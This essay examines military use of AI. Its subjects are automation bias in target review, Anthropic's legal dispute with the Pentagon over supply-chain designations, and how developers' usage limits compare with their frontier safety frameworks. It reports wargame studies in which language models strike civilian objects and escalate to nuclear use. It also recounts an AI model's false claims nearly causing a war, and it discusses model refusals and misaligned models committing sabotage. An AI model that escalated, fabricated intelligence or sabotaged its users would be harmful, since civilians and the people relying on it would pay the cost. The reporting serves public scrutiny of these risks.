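The first day's figures show roughly how closely people could have checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working in parallel all day without breaks would have had about 14 minutes for each target. Giving every target an hour of one person's attention would have taken 42 people working around the clock.

This calculation can't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, and the calculation assumes they did all the reviewing on the day, which they almost certainly didn't. Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which the military selects in advance. Former officials told Albergotti that military lawyers scrutinise the list it came from and that reviewers look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Some targets also need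 much less time than others. A reviewer can confirm a known radar station quickly, but should take longer over a building with a playground beside it.

The time spent on a review is also a poor measure of its quality. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, so 14 minutes would have been enough for a reviewer who thought to search the internet. A reviewer who spent two hours rereading the military's own database would still have seen a Guard facility. It matters most that reviewers check something besides the record that produced the recommendation.

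Better software could give reviewers more time to do this. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But commanders can use the time saved to work faster or cut staff instead. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If Cukor's 3 per cent applied to the older cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time. Twenty full-time analysts would do a third as much. The comparison is crude, because Cukor was speaking loosely and an exercise is not a war, but it shows how a faster system can reduce the human thought given to each target.

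### Is a person's approval a real check?

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended responses, usually correctly. When it didn't warn them of a problem, they missed the problem about two times in five, while students without the computer missed almost none. When it gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

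In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the same researchers tested a remedy by telling some participants they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. A human decision is therefore a better check when the person expects to have to answer for it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a larger test with a more military task, involving 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. Training therefore probably helps, although a short course might leave officers at the level of knowledge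 where people trust AI most.

None of these participants were targeting officers, who have more expertise and much more at stake. The closest evidence from war is testimony published in 2024 by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts must verify targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every strike, which would have satisfied a rule like Anthropic's.

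Minab only partly fits the laboratory pattern. The students had reliable instruments in front of them that contradicted the computer. The Minab reviewers had something comparable only if CNN's sources are right that the platform itself displayed a warning about old data. In that case, the reviewers had a reason to doubt the record. Otherwise, they may have made a reasonable judgement from false information, and more scepticism about AI would not have saved the school.

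A reviewer's independence matters more when the software is less accurate than the person. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. An analyst who accepted every label at that time would have done worse than one working alone. These figures describe computer vision, not Claude, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then.

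### What language models choose in simulated wars

If human approval is sometimes weak, it matters what the models recommend. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) playing the countries and choosing their military actions over many turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, but at very different rates. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian deaths as a crisis went on. An index of the expected harm from their chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

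Newer models have also escalated. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. The models produced fairly detailed reasoning about deception and credibility, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the result. The result may partly reflect the use of a game, since models can recognise a simulation in which nobody dies, and plenty of the fiction and strategy in their training data ends in a nuclear exchange.

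Both experiments let a model act for a whole government, which no developer permits and the Pentagon says it doesn't want. Drinkall also used off-the-shelf models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. The results are more useful as a warning about using models for advice. A planner who asks a model for three courses of action will probably choose one of them, and if the model tends to favour escalation, all three may be escalatory. Because the models differ, choosing a supplier also partly means choosing how much risk to civilians to accept, as Drinkall argues. The usage policies govern what customers do with a model, so they don't address what it tends to suggest.

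Intelligence work can be dangerous even when it involves no target list. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, recounts a report that the US and China came close to war because a human analyst's assessment relied on false claims from an AI model. Foreign intelligence analysis was the first military use Anthropic allowed, in 2024, and probably the one that seemed safest.

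### The case for permitting these uses

Defenders of the limits can answer some of this well, because a human decision keeps someone responsible and leaves someone able to refuse. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds. An officer can notice that something looks wrong, decline an order that is plainly unlawful, and face a court martial for giving a reckless one. Software that selects and attacks targets by itself removes all three possibilities. It also removes a practical restraint, since a government that needs thousands of people to approve its killings has to keep them willing to do so.

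Permitted uses may also save lives. The Minab error began with people, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make it. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and software comparing old and new images could have flagged the change. If Anthropic had refused all targeting work, the United States would still have bombed Iran, perhaps with less information about what it was hitting. Some wars are also defensive, and the same software that ranked targets in Iran could help an invaded country find the artillery shelling its towns.

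Anthropic never said its limits would keep Claude out of war. Amodei says the company supports national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Given that aim, the permitted uses are meant to help elected governments fight, so that help isn't a loophole in the limits. Someone who thinks AI companies should have no part in killing disagrees with the aim itself, and rewording the limits wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

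Whether the claim about saving lives holds depends heavily on the customer, though. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military mainly used these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon office that worked on preventing civilian deaths. A former branch chief there told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military must not strike. Software could have helped keep those lists current. The Pentagon had the tools for more careful targeting, but it seems to have used them mostly to speed targeting up.

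The argument about responsibility has a similar weakness. Skitka's participants were more careful because they expected to answer for their decisions. Nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had published no findings and named nobody responsible. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to hold back the investigation until after the midterm elections. An officer who watched this would have less reason to take extra time over the next target.

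### What is left of the objection

The weapons limit rules out drones that hunt through a city for anyone who matches a description, so it is not empty. Such weapons would let a few people kill on a scale that now requires the cooperation of many. The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, so the limit may matter more in five years than it does today.

But the limit does very little about the killing that AI already assists. It requires only that a human decide. An officer who checks a target against fresh images and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds both satisfy it, and Anthropic could not tell them apart, because it cannot see how the military uses Claude. A developer could write a stricter rule that forbids target selection unless the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the model, or one that forbids it unless someone has confirmed the location within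 the past month. The second rule would have covered Minab. Google's agreement comes closer to such a rule, because it mentions target selection, but its wording probably isn't binding.

The objection about foreigners still holds almost entirely. A mistake about someone abroad is more likely to lead to an air strike than a mistake about an American. It is dangerous for a government to watch its own voters, and that is a strong reason to forbid domestic surveillance, but forbidding it doesn't protect a family in Minab.

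## Can a government override a developer's limits, and should it?

Anthropic's two limits left the Pentagon free to do most of what it does in a war, but the US government still took unusual steps in response. It could get past a developer's terms by buying a model from someone else, ordering the developer to supply its model without the terms, or excluding the developer from military work as a supply chain risk. Within a week in early 2026, it threatened Anthropic with such an order and used the other two options.

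### Buying from someone else

The Pentagon can generally choose its suppliers, and neither side in Anthropic's lawsuits disputed this. When Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first blocked the government's measures in March, she specified that the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other AI providers. It was already doing so, having reached a deal with OpenAI to supply its classified networks on the day its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

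Even if the Pentagon switches from Claude to another supplier, its contractors may still use Claude in the products they sell to it. The government's lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers couldn't deal with this. Lin replied that the memorandum justifying the designation never mentioned the problem, and that ordinary rules did cover risky subcontractors. The rule she cited doesn't fit this problem very well, though, because it restricts subcontracts with companies that the government has formally barred or suspended, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. More simply, the Pentagon could have asked Palantir and other contractors to agree to a contract term excluding Claude from their Pentagon work.

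### The Defense Production Act threat

At the meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. The legal publication Lawfare said the Act would "potentially" have required this. The administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday, Lawfare reported, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches.

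An order under the Act could have required Anthropic to allow more uses of its existing model or to train a new one. Claude Gov was already running on the Pentagon's networks and Anthropic couldn't switch it off, so an order overriding the usage policy would have changed only what the Pentagon was allowed to do with it. But if Claude refused some of the uses the Pentagon wanted, Anthropic's engineers would have had to train a different model, one that the company considered unsafe. Forcing a company to design a new product against its own judgement is a much larger demand than forcing it to deliver an existing one.

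The threat later hurt the government in court, where Lin saw the same contradiction that Amodei had pointed out in February, between calling Anthropic essential and calling it dangerous. A supplier can be both, and governments often worry about a component because they depend on it. But an official who seriously feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would have little reason to force the company to supply more of them.

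### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed two similarly worded laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and the differences between them turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
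| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Keep the supplier out of certain sensitive systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the Pentagon's work |
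| What the Pentagon must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, in Anthropic's case | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress wrote § 3252 because it worried that a globalised computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack through the parts it bought. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Duffy notes that the government had never publicly designated a company under this law before Anthropic.

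Neither statute lets the defence secretary ban a company from the whole government, or stop military contractors from doing business with it outside their military work. On 27 February the government announced both measures. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, Hegseth's statement would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. The formal designations, one under each statute, followed on 3 March.

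Agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours or days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, the Treasury removed it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory power to order the boycott, but by late August he had not withdrawn the order.

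### Judge Lin finds retaliation

In California, Anthropic challenged the ban, the boycott and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

Lin relied mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for what they say on public questions. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government hardly contested the second point. On the first, it argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation aren't protected speech. Lin disagreed because the proper limits on military AI are a matter of great public concern.

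Lin relied mostly on what officials had written to determine the motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. She found this implausible. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years and had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its records contained no supply chain concern about the company until the dispute became public.

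Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

Lin then found no basis for the fear of sabotage. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future versions of the model. By the summer, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

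The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six committees identical letters that named none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

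There is strong evidence that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Lin is less convincing when she separates the company's public criticism from its refusal to sign, because the officials attacked both. Trump's complaint that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" was about the terms. Lin interpreted the word "strong-arm", which he and Hegseth both used, as meaning public pressure, but it could as easily mean hard bargaining.

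Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed the argument.

### The D.C. Circuit finds a risk without malice

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

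Katsas began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. He wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing things that government users asked for. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

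On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated the model, and the refusal denies the user a function. The majority then deferred to Hegseth on how dangerous that was. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and making important military operations fail.

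The argument has force from a soldier's point of view. If a model stops helping during a rescue, the developer's honourable reasons do not make the people waiting for the helicopter any safer. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same point in the only outside brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* states that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology, or to attach conditions to it, can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

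The majority's evidence is weaker than its argument. The known example of a refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the Claude Gov models that the Pentagon used. The majority also conflated the disputed contract term with any refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Removing the term would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to ask Claude to do, but not what Claude would refuse.

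The reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model. OpenAI says it has kept control over filters that can block the Pentagon's requests, and a blocked request counts as a denied function under the majority's definition. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude almost any AI developer it found troublesome, provided it made the required findings. A developer would be more exposed to exclusion if it built its limits into the model, where they are more likely to work, than if it only put them in writing.

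The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to respond. It found no retaliation because the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have struck down the exclusion because she thought the 2018 law didn't cover what Anthropic did. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and that the law covered "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly, in a contract the Pentagon could read.

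Her reading fits the list in the statute better. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so a catch-all phrase at the end of the list most naturally refers to more acts of that kind. If "manipulate" meant "control", every software company would manipulate its product by designing it. The majority does have a textual point, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law had "an adversary".

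Henderson was most concerned about the consequences of the majority's definition. Under that definition, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Suppliers routinely restrict how customers use their software. CCIA thinks the ruling gives the Pentagon a way to coerce companies over ordinary licence terms.

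At the hearing in May, according to Axios, she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

### The two rulings together

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott, the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
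| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Danger from Claude | No basis for fearing sabotage | Built-in restrictions could make an operation fail |
| Does the law require hostile conduct? | Yes | No |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Needed before the measures took effect | Prompt notice of the exclusion, then a chance to respond, was enough |
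| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The two courts disagreed largely because they were applying different statutes to different measures. A judge could hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under the older law and still find that "any person" in the newer one includes it. The courts also considered different dangers. Lin was addressing the claim that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, while Katsas was mostly concerned with restrictions that Anthropic openly builds in.

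The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute. Perhaps the government had both motives. The Pentagon would plausibly have removed Claude from its own systems once Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause, whatever the company told the press. The ban at agencies with no military role and the boycott are much harder to explain without a wish to punish. If the government did have both motives, each court was roughly right about the measures it reviewed, although calling Anthropic a supply chain risk still went further than ending a contract.

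Together, the rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including as a subcontractor. Other agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it in their other business. The Pentagon's exclusion has been in force almost continuously since March. The same three appeals judges refused to suspend it on 8 April, even though Lin had already blocked the other measures. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion in that order, which is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

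The government has continued to work with Anthropic in other areas, which weakens the government's case. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. White House officials and Amodei discussed further collaboration the same month. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

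Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. After her final decision in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

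As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that it will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, but the split vote and the breadth of the majority's definition give the other judges good reasons to review the case.

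### Who should decide?

The courts were deciding what the statutes and the Constitution allow. The political question is whether a company should be able to set any conditions on how its government fights.

The case for letting the government override a developer's limits starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, and Congress can summon a defence secretary or cut his budget, but they have no such power over Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. If the maker of the best model refused to let the Pentagon use it to defend Taiwan because the company's owner had factories in China, most of Anthropic's supporters would probably not call that a healthy check on power.

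The case for the developer starts with a company's ordinary freedom to decline work. An engineering firm may refuse to build a prison, and a consultancy may refuse to advise on deportations. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company may decide whether and to whom it sells, and adds that the Pentagon was equally entitled to find another supplier and "quietly move on". Anthropic can also cite its argument that surveillance law is outdated, which implies that "lawful" no longer matches the limits voters and legislators thought they had set.

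Almost everyone agrees that a company may refuse to sell to the Pentagon, and that it should not sell a weapon and then secretly disable it. Anthropic did something in between by offering its product for some uses and openly excluding others. Whether this is more like refusing to sell or like keeping control of a weapon after selling it depends mainly on whether the customer could use another supplier.

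The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits and use other suppliers. Trump wrote of Claude, "We don't need it, we don't want it", and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. Anthropic's terms governed only one product, which the Pentagon was free to reject, so they gave the company no veto over military operations. This badly weakens the argument that the government had to punish Anthropic to keep control of its own wars.

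The government does have a reply, because for a while the Pentagon was not entirely free to leave. It was still relying on Claude when the war with Iran began, and a customer in that position has good reason to worry about what its supplier will do next. That worry supports ordinary precautions, such as keeping a second supplier and writing a handover period into the contract, and it might support a narrow order keeping Claude out of Pentagon systems. But it is no reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or to forbid a contractor to use it in unrelated work.

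The existence of other suppliers also weakens Anthropic's position. If the Pentagon can use xAI's models for purposes Anthropic excludes, then Anthropic's contract does nothing to close the gap in the law that Amodei described, and it protects Americans only from those uses of Claude. The limit would work much better if every leading developer adopted it, but it would also be harder to defend, because the Pentagon would have nowhere else to go and a handful of executives would in effect have made a rule for the armed forces that nobody voted for.

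If all the leading developers refused a use that the government thought vital, the government would have a better claim to override them, but the method would still matter. An act of Congress requires a public debate and a recorded vote, and courts can review it. A supply chain designation requires a written finding by one official, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading, courts will mostly defer to that official. Compelling a company to help with surveillance of its own country's citizens would also remove one of the few obstacles to a government that meant to abuse that surveillance. That is a reason to leave such a power with Congress.

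### What Congress could settle

When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she wrote that the underlying disputes about surveillance and autonomous weapons were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees and says they belong to Congress. *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026) also calls for legislation. Alan Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but someone who sided with the Pentagon could also want Congress to legislate, since the Pentagon's main complaint was that a company had made a decision that belonged to elected officials.

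In 2026, Democratic senators Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Adam Schiff of California proposed legal limits on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill is more cautious, since it would write the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Such limits usually have the best chance of passing as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. But the House and Senate must first agree on a single text, and they often drop provisions at that stage.

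Unlike a developer's contract, a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including models from companies that asked for no limits. The "all lawful uses" clause, which now works against developers' restrictions, would help enforce the limit, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful. If Congress required a warrant before an agency could analyse purchased location data about Americans, every supplier's contract would exclude warrantless analysis without being renegotiated. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the rule, since its authority covers only requirements that are not in statute. A developer that restricted only what the law forbade could hardly be accused of dictating to the military.

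How much this would achieve depends on the wording. The Senate committee's phrase would not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit would remain stricter than the law. The phrase also does not cover surveillance, where the gap between what is legal and what AI makes possible is widest.

Congress might also legislate in the opposite direction, by requiring AI suppliers to the military to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer sell with its own limits on lawful use.

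Congress could also change the government's powers over suppliers. It could specify whether the Defense Production Act lets the government remove the usage terms from an AI model. It could also amend § 4713 to require an intent to harm the United States. That would settle the disagreement between Katsas and Henderson for future cases, whatever the full court decides in this one.

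## Does a partial limit count as a safety commitment?

Until Congress acts, the developers' limits are the main written barrier to several uses that the law allows. People often call these limits safety commitments, partly because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. The label matters because a company that makes a safety commitment invites the public to rely on it.

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to limit a danger from its models, specific enough that outsiders could recognise a breach. A dairy does something comparable if it promises to recall any batch in which it finds salmonella. Everyone knows what the danger is and what would break the promise. When the dairy keeps the promise, fewer people fall ill, and customers learn something about the dairy because recalls cost it money. If it wants to loosen its testing rules, it has to go through a regulator.

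A military limit should meet the same requirements. It should address a named danger, make a breach recognisable, require the developer to give something up, have a known procedure for change, and have some effect on the danger.

### How Anthropic's two limits do

| Requirement | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass domestic surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named danger | Yes: an unreliable model kills the wrong people and no human catches the error | Yes: a government uses a model that works well to watch its own population |
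| Recognisable breach | Mostly, though weapons that an operator only supervises are unclear | Only in extreme cases, because "mass" has no threshold |
| Cost to the developer | Yes, though the two sides may have nearly settled the wording | Yes: this seems to be the limit that ended the talks |
| Known procedure for change | None that outsiders can see | None that outsiders can see |
| Effect on the danger | Very little so far | Small while other developers supply the Pentagon |

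The surveillance limit can count as a safety commitment even though the danger comes from the customer rather than from a fault in the model. Developers' safety plans also cover people who would use a working model to make a biological weapon.

Recognising a breach is harder. A senior official told Axios in February that there was considerable grey area around what the two categories covered. He was arguing for dropping the limits, but anyone trying to hold the Pentagon to them would face the same problem. Even a clear breach might never reach a judge because, as the Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out, it would be hard to bring a contract lawsuit over classified actions.

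Anthropic clearly meets the requirement about cost. OpenAI and Google gained classified business while adopting their versions of the limits, so nobody yet knows what either company would give up to keep those limits.

The military limits are weakest in their procedure. If Anthropic wanted to define "mass" more narrowly in its next government contract, no published rule would require it to submit the change to its board or tell the public, although it has such rules for other dangers.

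### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing their strongest models for severe dangers and acting on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, including ones from xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

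None of the three main frameworks lists military use as a danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers chemical and biological weapons, models that automate research, and misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) in sensitive positions. It mentions government only as a place where a misaligned model might one day commit sabotage. The two military limits instead concern how the Pentagon might use Claude.

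OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds nuclear and radiological weapons, and large-scale manipulation.

In these documents, OpenAI and Google both count a model's hacking ability as a danger, but they have malicious attackers in mind, not a military customer that buys the same ability for its own operations. Anthropic's framework no longer mentions cyber operations, and Anthropic has let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive ones.

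OpenAI also publishes the criteria a danger must meet to become a tracked category. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Fully autonomous weapons might pass most of these tests. A swarm that misidentified its targets could kill thousands within hours, although such weapons are less clearly new, since some could already pick their own targets before 2021. Mass surveillance fails on severity because OpenAI measures harm in casualties and dollars, and a government may track everyone's movements and associations without causing any casualties. Surveillance does well on newness, since Amodei argued that AI supplies labour no government had before. OpenAI chose which harms the severity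 test counts, and it could have included the harms of surveillance.

The military limits may still be related to safety even though they fall outside these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones the company cares about, and that its usage policy deals with others. But because the scaling policy omits the military limits, its safeguards don't cover them. Changes to the scaling policy need the board's approval, and Anthropic must publish the new text with a record of the differences. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

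In 2024, Anthropic reported several of its own shortfalls, including a round of tests it finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody outside the company could produce a comparable list for the military limits.

Version 3.0 also may not require risk reports on Claude Gov. It requires regular reports on "all publicly deployed models", and on models used inside Anthropic if they pose significant extra risks. A model sold only to national security agencies doesn't fit either description very well, though Anthropic may include it anyway.

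Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and so is presumably responsible for checking a Pentagon agreement for catastrophic risk. But the policy gives the officer no rule about target lists or purchased location data.

### The promise Anthropic dropped the same day

Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

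Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. In the new version, the most demanding protections became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following them unilaterally. Anthropic kept a narrower duty to delay, which applies if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

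Anthropic's reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

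*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitment was worth anything. Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI. They note that the old promise always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections.

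Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Still, they fault the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding, and they worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports that came with it.

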